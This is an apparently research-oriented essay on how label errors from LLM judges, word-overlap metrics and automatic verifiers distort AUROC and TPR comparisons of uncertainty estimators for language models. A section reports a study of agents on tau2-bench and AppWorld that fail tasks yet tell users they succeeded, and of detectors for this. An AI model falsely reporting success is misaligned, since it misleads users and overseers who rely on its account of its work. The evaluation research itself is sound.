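Errors are independent of the score if the failures that the assessor misses have the same distribution of scores as the failures that the assessor catches, and likewise for good outputs with right and wrong labels. Measured AUROC is the chance that a random labeled failure outscores a random labeled non-failure. Such pairs come in four kinds:

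| The labeled failure is really a | The labeled non-failure is really a | Share of pairs | Chance that the labeled failure scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure | non-failure | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUROC |
| failure | failure | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| non-failure | non-failure | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| non-failure | failure | ab | 1 − true AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

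measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2.

Label errors multiply the estimator's distance from 0.5 by 1 − a − b. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same relation, stated for a loss on wrongly ordered pairs, to train on corrupted labels.

The base rate of failures doesn't affect true AUROC, but it has a large effect on measured AUROC when some labels are wrong. Suppose an assessor mislabels 5% of outputs at random, and an estimator has a true AUROC of 0.90. If half of 10,000 outputs are failures, then 5% of the outputs labeled as failures are good, 5% of those labeled as good are failures, and the measured AUROC is 0.86. If only 500 are failures, the assessor correctly labels 475 of them but also labels 475 of the 9,500 good outputs as failures. Half of the labeled failures are then good outputs, and the measured AUROC is 0.70.

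*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for random errors: true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the share of labels flipped. This is the formula above with a = b = p, which holds only if failures and non-failures are equally common. The appendix mentions a class balance assumption, but the main text omits it.

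The assumption fits some of their own data poorly. Their judges labeled 94% of the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B's answers to SQuAD reading comprehension questions as correct. If 2% of those labels were flipped at random, nearly a third of the labeled failures would be correct answers. A true AUROC of 0.90 would then appear as 0.77, while the simpler formula gives 0.88.

As long as a + b is below 1, independent errors don't change how estimators rank by AUROC, apart from sampling error, but they do shrink the gaps between them. At the 5% base rate, estimators with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 have measured AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.67. This halves the gap, so telling the estimators apart takes at least four times as many outputs. Comparisons across datasets are affected more, because a and b differ between datasets and a lower AUROC on one may only mean that its labels are worse.

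*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) describes AUROC under independent errors as "noisy but unbiased". This is true of the ranking of estimators, but the AUROC values themselves move toward 0.5, as the paper's appendix shows. The derivation uses "TPR" for the share of accepted answers that are actually correct, which is 1 − b here, not for the estimator's true-positive rate.

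In principle, a researcher can undo the shrinkage by carefully re-checking a sample of the labels to estimate a and b:

true AUROC = ½ + (measured AUROC − ½)/(1 − a − b).

The corrected AUROC is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b. Suppose the measured AUROC is 0.70, b is close to zero, and 50 of 100 re-checked failures turn out to be good outputs. The 95% interval for a is then about 40% to 60%, and the corrected AUROC could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.00. The correction also requires independence. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best achievable AUROC from corrupted soft labels, has a similar limitation because its corruption model does not cover arbitrary errors that depend on the individual item.

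Independence is a strong assumption, because the failures assessors miss are mostly subtle, and estimators probably score subtle failures differently from blatant ones.

### Why a low false-positive rate is more fragile

The measured FPR is the share of labeled non-failures that the estimator flags. A share 1 − b of these really are good, and the estimator flags them at its true FPR. The rest are missed failures, which it flags at its true TPR. So

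measured FPR = (1 − b) × FPR + b × TPR,

and by the same reasoning, measured TPR = (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR.

Suppose an estimator ranks every failure above every good output. The assessor never fails a good output but misses some failures, so a is zero and b is 2%. Among 1,000 labeled non-failures, 20 are missed failures, and they have the highest scores. A 1% FPR allows only ten flags, so the researcher has to raise the threshold until it flags only half of the missed failures. At that threshold, the estimator also flags only half of the failures that the assessor caught. The measured TPR is 50% and the measured AUROC is 0.99, although the estimator is perfect.

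| b (with a = 0) | Measured AUROC of a perfect estimator | Measured TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.99 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 10% |

When half of all outputs fail, an assessor who misses one failure in 20 produces labels with a b of almost 5%. When failures are rare, missed failures hardly matter because they are few compared with the good outputs. The main problem is then good outputs labeled as failures. In the earlier case, with a 5% base rate and 5% of labels flipped, a perfect estimator gets an AUROC of 0.75 and a TPR of about 50% at 1% FPR.

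Unlike AUROC, the TPR at a low FPR can rank estimators in the wrong order even when the label errors are independent. Estimator A from the comparison of ROC curves has a true TPR of 60.4% at 1% FPR. With b at 2% and a at zero, its measured TPR is 50%, the same as the perfect estimator's, because failures mislabeled as good count as false alarms when flagged, and they bring the FPR to 1% before either estimator flags a good output.

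Another estimator might catch 45% of failures with no false alarms and 90% at an FPR of 0.5%. It is far better than A at a true FPR of 1%, but its measured detection rate is only 48%. The wrong labels in effect move the comparison to a true FPR close to zero, where A is stronger.

### Errors that follow the score

Of 100 outputs, 50 are failures, but the assessor passes ten of those failures, so the labels show 40 failures and 60 non-failures. One estimator ranks all 50 true failures above the 50 good outputs. Another ranks the 40 labeled failures above the other 60 outputs. Both order the outputs randomly within each group. The TPR figures below are for a large set with the same proportions.

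| | Tracks the truth | Copies the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| True AUROC | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Measured AUROC | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| True TPR at 1% FPR | 100% | 80% |
| Measured TPR at 1% FPR | 6% | 100% |

Both measures now rank the worse estimator higher. A larger sample with the same kind of errors would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a second formula for errors that depend on the output. It combines the estimator's AUROC on the correctly labeled outputs, its AUROC on the mislabeled ones, and the number of each. The formula cannot distinguish the two estimators in this example, because both have an AUROC of 1.00 on the correctly labeled outputs and all ten mislabeled outputs are failures. Its derivation assumes that a caught failure and a missed one are equally likely to have the higher score, but the estimator that copies the assessor always gives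 the caught failure the higher score.

Santilli and colleagues conclude that measured AUROC will be higher than true AUROC if the assessor tends to wrongly pass the answers that the estimator is confident about. This does not always follow. Such errors push the measured value above what independent errors would give, but the shrinkage toward 0.5 remains and may be larger. For example, a perfect estimator has a true AUROC of 1, so its measured AUROC can never be higher.

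An estimator doesn't have to see the labels to share the assessor's errors. It is enough that some property of the text affects both.

### Answer length as a shared cause

Santilli and colleagues found that answer length is such a property. They tested eight estimators on four sets of factual questions, using four language models with about seven billion parameters each, and judged the answers with seven assessors. Some assessors measured word overlap with a reference answer, some compared text embeddings, and two were language models. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether a text agrees with a reference. The other was Qwen2.5-72B, which they gave the question, the reference and the answer, and used to classify whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Changing only the assessor changed the ranking of the estimators.

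Sequence probability gives long answers high uncertainty scores, and word-overlap formulas penalize them too. ROUGE-L, in its usual F1 form, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference in order) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the answer contains). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1.00, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words match nothing. A threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would label this correct sentence a failure. Sequence probability probably also gave the sentence a higher uncertainty score than "Paris", so the label error makes the estimator look better than it is.

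Santilli and colleagues used the number of tokens or characters in an answer as its uncertainty score to show that length alone could produce good results. This score was competitive with real estimators when a word-overlap or embedding formula assigned the labels, but it came last when language models assigned them.

Four people labeled each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. Labels from the two language models agreed best with the human labels, followed by the recall half of ROUGE-L, which checks only whether the answer contains the whole reference. Recall doesn't depend on the answer's length, but it accepts an answer that lists several guesses as long as one of them is right.

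The other formulas depended heavily on where the researcher set the threshold. Santilli and colleagues found that the threshold that best matched human judgments varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were. A badly chosen threshold gave almost every answer the same label. Lowering the threshold is not a general solution, because it can also mark wrong answers as correct. If the reference is "John Smith", the wrong answer "John Brown" scores 0.50, well above the correct sentence about Paris.

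Ielanskyi and colleagues found a more basic problem in widely used implementations of two other overlap formulas. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words. The code returns zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most references in these question sets have one or two words, so for many questions every answer was labelled incorrect because the reference was too short.

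### Choosing the assessor that suits the method

A researcher could make a new estimator look better by trying several assessors and reporting the most favorable one. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this would help. For each of 14 methods, they counted how often it ranked in the top three in their question-answering experiments, first when averaging over several language models as judges, and then when using the assessor and threshold most favorable to that method. The table shows six of the methods.

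| Method | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favorable assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity (based on the average token log-probability) | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the single most likely answer (G-NLL) | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| Token probabilities weighted by relevance (TokenSAR) | 6% | 6% |

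Part of the increase would occur even if the assessors differed only by chance, since the best of many noisy results is usually better than the average. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because on two of the datasets the rankings formed two groups, one from the judges and one from most of the word-overlap formulas. BLEU and ROUGE-2 were closer to the judges, though this may mean little because of the bug.

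Answer length is among the top three in 31% of experiments here with an average of judges, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it came last when language models assigned the labels. They had asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest that a model may write more when it lacks the knowledge to answer, in which case length is real evidence of failure. A correlation between length and the labels therefore does not prove that the labels are biased. Testing for bias requires labels from an assessor whose errors are known not to depend on length.

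### What averaging over judges repairs

A language model judge's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, with the choice of model, or when the same model answers again. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and then averaging the results. They report that with a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could be as high as 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halved this standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further gain. The judging cost only roughly $40 for all their experiments.

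The halving is weaker evidence than it seems. To get these figures, Ielanskyi and colleagues computed one AUROC for each of 14 judge calls, drew from these 14 values at random with replacement, and averaged the draws. The standard deviation of the average is always inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so four draws halve it whatever the judges have in common. The calculation is useful for showing how much the choice of judge matters, but it cannot show whether the average over judges is close to the true AUROC.

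Even if the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the scores, averaging their AUROCs does not undo the shrinkage. If three judges each mislabel 5% of outputs at random, and 5% of outputs are failures, an estimator whose true AUROC is 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.70 with each judge, so the average is also 0.70. Combining the judges' labels by majority vote works better, because the majority is wrong only when at least two judges mislabel the same output. That happens for 0.7% of outputs, and the measured AUROC is 0.85.

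Comparing judges is also a good way to find faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labeling problems in the majority. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its labeled answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year" without naming a year.

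Human labels may not correct errors in the reference answers. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer matched the reference. This is a sensible way to test the judges, but both annotators and judges would accept an answer that agrees with a wrong reference. High agreement between them therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error. Searching for disagreement among judges would also miss it if they all followed the same wrong reference.

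### Errors that judge and estimator share

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges where possible, after checking them against human labels. On their evidence, these judges are much better than word overlap, at least for short answers to factual questions. Long answers are harder to judge. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out that benchmarks for long texts often split them into small claims and have a language model verify each one, and that both steps can introduce errors.

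A more serious objection is that the judge and the estimator may both rely on language models that make the same mistakes. In the sotorasib example, the answers vary between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, so semantic entropy should be high. But if the model that groups the answers treats the two names as equivalent, the entropy will be low. A judge that makes the same mistake will accept G12D as matching the reference, G12C. The evaluation will then credit the estimator with assigning low uncertainty to a correct answer, when it actually missed an error.

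P(True) could have the same problem if the judge and the tested model make the same factual error, though a judge with a reference answer is less likely to make it. Classifiers trained on a judge's labels are the most exposed, because they are trained to reproduce its judgments. Santilli and colleagues trained some classifiers on labels from Qwen2.5-72B and others on word-overlap labels, and found that the classifiers' relative performance varied dramatically with the assessor. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts existing uncertainty scores to fit correctness labels and reports that even noisy labels help. This method carries the same risk if one assessor supplies the labels for both fitting and testing.

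Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that using one model as both judge and part of the estimator could inflate the results, but they consider this mitigated because judges rarely make the errors that would cause it. That is reasonable for AUROC, but even rare errors can make a comparison of TPRs at 1% FPR useless. Suppose half of all outputs are failures and the judge misses 2% of them, so that b is about 2%. An estimator that tracks the truth then has a measured AUROC of 0.99, and one that copies the judge has 1.00, so the distortion is small. At 1% FPR, the first has a measured TPR of 50% and the second 100%, while their true TPRs are 100% and 98%.

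Averaging over several judges would remove the problem only if their errors differed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by having models choose the better of two responses. They formed ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

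n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is about 3.5 for these ten. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Some of that correlation may come from wrong reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, accurate judges will usually all disagree with it, and Hossain and colleagues' method will record a shared error. Suppose each judge is really wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of the others, and 3.5% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges would then appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.37. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of reference labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, whose own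 errors are so common that a few wrong labels have little effect.

Their experiment also concerns preferences between responses. Checking a short answer against a reference is easier, and the correlation there could be lower. Still, other studies have also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are accurate, and also when they share a developer or a base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and judges built specifically to make decisions. It could not determine the cause, but it lists disagreement among the human raters as one possibility, so some of these apparent errors may not be errors.

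It is less clear how to choose judges whose errors differ. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as strong models from the same company (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). The errors of strong and weak models were much less correlated, at 0.07. But judges with different errors are of limited use if they make many more errors. A majority vote of six strong and five weak judges was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

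Ielanskyi and colleagues' panel was not very diverse. They list 16 combinations of model, prompt and sampling temperature, 11 of which use a Llama-3 model, and the panel also judged answers from several Llama-3 models. Their results don't show that this favored a particular estimator, but averaging over the panel would not have removed such an effect.

None of these studies directly measures how strongly a judge's errors correlate with an estimator's scores, which determines whether the comparison is biased. Measuring this requires outputs with more reliable labels, either from careful experts or from tasks where a program can check the answer. A researcher can then test whether the failures the judge missed have lower uncertainty scores than the failures it caught. If they do, the judge's labels make the estimator look better than they would if the judge's errors were independent of the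 scores.

When experts can re-check only some of the labels, a fair comparison requires them to re-check the highest-scoring outputs from every estimator, together with a random sample of the outputs that no estimator flagged, and to use the same corrected labels for all estimators. Re-checking only an estimator's apparent false alarms, meaning outputs that the judge passed and the estimator flagged, would correct some estimators' results much more than others. In the example with 100 outputs, it would quickly correct the result for the estimator that tracks the truth, because all ten missed failures are at the top of its list of passed outputs. It would leave the estimator that copies the judge looking nearly perfect, because that estimator's ten highest-scoring passed outputs contain fewer than two missed failures on average.

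## Test environments in which failure can be checked exactly

Testing whether a judge's errors favor one estimator over another requires labels that don't come from a judge. A verifiable environment provides these labels through a set of tasks in which a program or an exact answer, called the verifier, determines whether an output failed. A verifier usually gives the same verdict each time, takes little compute, and has no access to the uncertainty score. In many of these environments, the researcher can also change one feature of a task, such as its length, and still know how to check the new version.

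### Four kinds of environment

In coding tasks, the model writes a program and unit tests check it. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so many different programs can pass.

Other tasks require text that meets a formal constraint, such as avoiding a certain word. A short script can check the constraint regardless of the text's other content.

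In generated tasks with one exact long answer, a program makes up the question and works out the answer, for example by filling two matrices with random numbers and multiplying them. The researcher can generate a practically unlimited number of new questions and knows what every item in each answer should be.

In agent tasks, a language model uses software tools over many steps, for example to rebook a flight. A verifier checks whether the final state of the system, such as the airline's database, matches the state the task requires.

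| Environment | Difficulty | Length | Base rate of failures | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with unit tests | Depends on the problems chosen | Hard to fix, because long and short programs can both pass | Depends on the problems and the model | Usually unknown |
| Text under formal constraints | Depends on the number and type of constraints | Can be the same for good and bad texts | Exact, if the researcher supplies the bad texts | Known, if the researcher plants the error |
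| Generated long answers | Rises with the size of the problem | Rises with the size of the problem | Rises with the size of the problem | Known for every item |
| Agent tasks | Depends on the tasks chosen | Depends on the agent | Depends on the tasks and the agent | Unknown from the final state alone |

These controls let a researcher test whether an estimator detects failures or just tracks length and difficulty.

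An exact check may cover only part of an output. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) analyzes 685,000 responses to science questions that require reasoning, with multiple-choice and arithmetic answers as the ground truth. Such an answer key checks only the final answer, so a response passes even if it reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out.

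### Finding the error in a long answer

Most tests of estimators give one score to a whole answer. SALT, which Amit and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference, can test them on every item of a long one. The main results cover 55 models and six generated tasks:

- multiplying matrices;
- computing Kronecker products (every entry of one matrix times every entry of another);
- predicting the output of a Python function;
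- deducing truth values from logical formulas;
- replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner;
- listing all the words of one kind in a passage, in order.

The 1,748 questions have 54,797 answer items in total. An item counts as correct only if it exactly matches the item at the same position in the right answer.

Tasks with simple rules can still produce many failures. The DNA task only requires swapping A with T and C with G, yet on average 37.8% of the items the models wrote were correct, compared with 68.0% in the Python task.

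Amit and colleagues scored both single items and lines, such as the rows of a matrix, and across models AUROC was significantly higher for lines. They also calculated AUROC within each answer, comparing its wrong items only with its right ones, and many models scored between 0.45 and 0.70. This within-answer AUROC matters most to a user who has one long answer and wants to find its errors.

Lines may be easier to rank because an estimator only has to detect an error somewhere in the line, and a score based on many tokens is less noisy. But some of the gap probably comes from the matching rule. Suppose a passage mentions a cat, a dog, a horse and a cow, and the model leaves out the cat. Its answer, "dog horse cow", has no correct items, because each word is one place too early. The model may rightly have given "horse" a high probability, but the matching rule labels that item a failure.

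Amit and colleagues tried a more lenient matching rule that allows for omitted and extra items, and measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error. That makes sense for matrices, but in a word list one omission can produce a dozen labeled failures, most of which no reasonable score would flag. The gap between lines and items was much larger for word lists than for DNA. Amit and colleagues mention the matching rule as a possible cause but don't claim to explain the gap fully.

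### Editing what the model has already written

In the DNA task, each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter in the question, so Amit and colleagues could edit the earlier part of a model's answer without changing the correct next letter. They replaced correct letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with correct ones, had the model write the next letter again, and compared the result with the original.

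Earlier errors caused later ones. At the average measured rate, changing the earlier text from entirely wrong to entirely correct would raise the chance of a correct next letter by 37 percentage points, with the last ten letters held equal. The last ten letters had a further effect of about 19 points. Adding errors lowered accuracy two to six times as much as removing them raised it, depending on which letters changed and what else the analysis held equal.

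Longer answers also tended to have more errors, although the experiment did not vary length directly. Amit and colleagues treat length as a secondary cause because 95% of the drop in accuracy occurs within about the first 67 letters. But when the earlier text has no errors, their fitted chance of a correct next letter still falls from 92% at the start to about 23% for the longest answers. Long answers without errors are probably rare in this task, so the 23% figure may be partly an extrapolation.

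Errors within one answer are linked, so a test has less independent data than its number of items would imply. The DNA task has almost 29,000 items but only 300 questions, and an early error can cause many later ones. A confidence interval for AUROC should therefore come from resampling whole answers instead of single items. AUROC also gives every wrong item the same weight, but a user who could correct the first error and let the model continue would benefit most from having that error flagged.

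### Reasoning before answering

Amit and colleagues also compared matched pairs of models, one of which was trained to reason before answering, and ran ordinary models with and without a prompt to think step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy, by a median of about 78% for the models trained to reason, but lowered AUROC.

The size of the drop is uncertain. It is reported as 23.3% in the paper's main text, but the median drops in an appendix are about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for the prompt alone and 11.6% for both together. A 23.3% drop would reduce an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.54, while a 5% drop would reduce it to 0.67.

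Amit and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less able to distinguish their own errors. They may be right, but their results have other possible explanations. One is that a model that reasons avoids many easy mistakes, and the ones that remain are probably harder to detect. AUROC would then fall because the failures have changed, which is why Estienne and colleagues warned against comparing the AUROC of systems that gave different answers. A fairer comparison would use only items that both models got right or both got wrong.

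The other explanation is that the scores are computed only from the final answer. A model that has worked out a matrix in its reasoning mostly copies the result into its answer, so the copied tokens will have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the result is right. Estimators that compare repeated samples might not have this problem, since two attempts at the same matrix could come out differently, but the study did not test them.

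### Different answers that all comply

SALT doesn't cover the common situation in which many different answers are acceptable. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, using IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt combines a task, such as writing a resume, with an instruction that a script can check, such as avoiding certain keywords.

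They argue that semantic entropy is a poor fit for such tasks. In their example, one response says that regular exercise strengthens muscles and another says that it reduces stress. Both follow the instruction, but neither entails the other, so semantic entropy puts them in different groups and gives a high uncertainty score.

Heo and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, but the problem follows from its definition. If ten equally weighted samples all follow the instruction but each makes a different point, the entropy is ln 10 (about 2.30), the maximum for ten samples, although nothing failed. If all ten make the same point and break the instruction in the same way, the entropy is zero. Grouping the samples by whether they comply would fix this, but it requires a compliance check, which would make the estimator unnecessary.

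To separate the effects of length and difficulty, Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 write correct, slightly incorrect and completely incorrect responses of similar length. Four small models from 2023 and 2024 then scored them. A more realistic version used responses from several models at their natural length. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models.

| Estimator | Obvious violations, similar length | Subtle violations, similar length | Natural responses |
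|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| P(True), normalized | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Sequence probability | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |

Sequence probability beats stated confidence on natural responses but does no better than guessing when the responses are similar in length, so its advantage probably comes from length differences. On subtle violations, every estimator performs close to guessing.

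One drawback of this control is that the models scored text that GPT-4 had written. Their own mistakes might affect the token probabilities and activations differently.

Tasks with many acceptable answers are also a problem for judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested estimators on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with unit tests, and on COLLIE, a set of requests for text under constraints that a program can check. They ranked the estimators using these exact checks, then again using language-model judges and word-overlap formulas. On COLLIE, only the largest judges gave rankings that correlated with the exact one, and only with a prompt adapted to such tasks. A model's text and the reference text can both meet every constraint and have nothing else in common, so a judge that looks for matching meaning will mark correct texts as wrong. Good results for a judge on short factual answers are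 therefore weak evidence that it will work on tasks like these.

### Rankings that change with the task

Ielanskyi and colleagues also ran two tests that don't require judging the answer. The first measures whether questions that are unanswerable or have no settled answer get higher uncertainty scores than ordinary questions. The second shuffles some of the words in a story and measures whether the uncertainty score for a question about the story rises with the share of words moved.

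The labels in the first test come from how the questions were written, and those in the second are exact because the researcher knows how many words were moved. But in both tests the labels describe the question rather than the model's answer. A model may answer correctly from a half-shuffled story, or correctly say that a question has no answer. An estimator that gives these outputs high uncertainty scores does well on the tests but would raise false alarms in use.

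To combine all their experiments, Ielanskyi and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each experiment with one model and one dataset counts as a game between two estimators, and the one that predicts the labels better wins. If estimators A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about ten games out of eleven.

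No estimator was best across all tasks. G-NLL and EigenScore did well on the longer outputs of the coding tasks. G-NLL uses the probability of the single most likely answer, and EigenScore measures how much a model's activations vary between sampled answers. P(True) did not excel on any task. Answer length very strongly predicted how thoroughly a story had been shuffled, and the story-shuffling test was also the only one in which dividing a score by length helped.

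The SALT results also favor scores without a length correction, since the plain sum of log-probabilities ranked items best. This is not surprising in arithmetic, because longer numbers offer more chances for a mistake.

Elo ratings count only wins, not the margin of victory. An estimator that beats another by 0.001 AUROC in every experiment gets the same lead as one that wins every experiment by 0.2, although the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings are most useful when shown with the AUROC differences they are based on.

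Rankings can also change between tasks that all have exact answers. Amit and colleagues ranked their scores by AUROC on SALT and on two other benchmarks. The rank correlation with SALT's line-level results was 0.68 for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems with numerical answers. Agreement was weak for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent can fail a task and still tell the user that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and studies it on two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In AppWorld, they carry out tasks in personal apps such as email and payments.

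The tau2-bench data consist of 9,876 runs by eight model families. The final state of the environment shows exactly which runs failed, and 1,730 did. Advani labeled a failed run a "false success" if the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "successfully", which gave 616 cases. This label is not exact, since human readers agreed with the method on only 91.5% of the 200 runs they checked.

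Advani then tested how well different methods separate the false successes from the 8,146 real successes. Simple classifiers based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data. Five language models acting as judges, with several different prompts, reached at most 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to rate a run as more complete if the agent's message sounded confident, whether or not the run had succeeded.

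The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. The classifiers rely on the vocabulary of one domain. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70.

Advani reports that at the same flag rate, the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. This comparison is flawed because the two appear to have been tested on sets of runs with different base rates of false success. The base rate equals precision times the flag rate, divided by the true-positive rate. Applied to the published figures, this formula implies that about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At a base rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The table therefore adds false-positive rates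 calculated from the published figures.

| Share of runs flagged | Detector's TPR | Detector's FPR | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 16% |

The detector is still much better. At a false positive rate of about 15%, it catches 89% of false successes, while the judge catches about a quarter.

Every run in the AppWorld test failed, so its figures do not measure how well failures are detected. The agent reported success in 1,425 runs and admitted failure in 454. The detector's AUROC of 0.95 shows that the sequence of tool calls predicts which failed runs end in a false claim of success. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would say no with equal confidence every time and get an AUROC of 0.50, so the best judge's 0.54 is not evidence that the judges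 did badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.27 with one prompt is more informative, because it means the judge usually rated runs with false claims as more complete than runs with admitted failures.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Amit and colleagues describe SALT as a "zero-noise" benchmark. This is fair for a program that multiplies matrices, provided that users accept its matching rule, but many other verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for training language models. Many of these rewards come from the same kinds of checkers that benchmarks use.

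Programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example because they don't recognize 0.5 as equal to 1/2. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such checkers accepted an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites.

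If 38.5% of labeled failures are really correct answers, and these errors are independent of the score, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.75. Independence is doubtful, because checkers tend to reject unusual formats and a model probably gives those formats a lower probability. A low sequence probability on a correct answer that the checker could not parse would then count as detecting a failure.

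Unit tests more often err by passing wrong programs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests, the largest drops in measured success rates ranged from 19% to 29%. Stricter tests can also fail correct programs. Inspection found faults in only about half of the programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a similar benchmark, but failed an extended set.

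Both kinds of error occur in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker found a fix known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary outputs pass the tests despite being wrong.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder reported on the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark. Still, at least 82 problems, or 16% of the total, are flawed in this way, and they are among the problems that account for most of a strong model's labeled failures.

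A formal proof can also pass a proof checker without solving the intended problem. A checker such as Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and that statement may misrepresent the problem.

Collecting more outputs does not always reduce these errors, because many of them come from the question rather than from individual outputs. For example, a flawed test can reject every correct solution to its problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same question, although some of that correlation may come from question difficulty.

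### Too few failures on easy tasks

A strong model rarely fails an easy task, so the measures depend on a handful of outputs. To estimate a TPR with a standard error of s, a researcher needs about

TPR × (1 − TPR) / s²

failures. For a TPR of 60% and a standard error of five percentage points, this is 96 failures. If half of all outputs fail, about 200 outputs are enough. If 1% fail, the researcher needs 9,600, and if 0.1% fail, 96,000.

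The telecom part of tau2-bench has too few false successes to measure a true positive rate (TPR) precisely. Only 15 of its 4,050 runs are false successes, so a TPR of 60% would have a standard error of about 13 points. Advani therefore leaves telecom out of the main results on transfer between domains.

Wrongly failing good outputs also distorts the results more when real failures are rare, so a better model can make an estimator look worse. If a verifier wrongly fails 5% of good outputs at random, and the share of outputs that really fail drops from 50% to 2%, an estimator's measured AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.62 even if its true AUROC stays at 0.90. When a benchmark has few failures left, the most useful check is to read every output marked as a failure.

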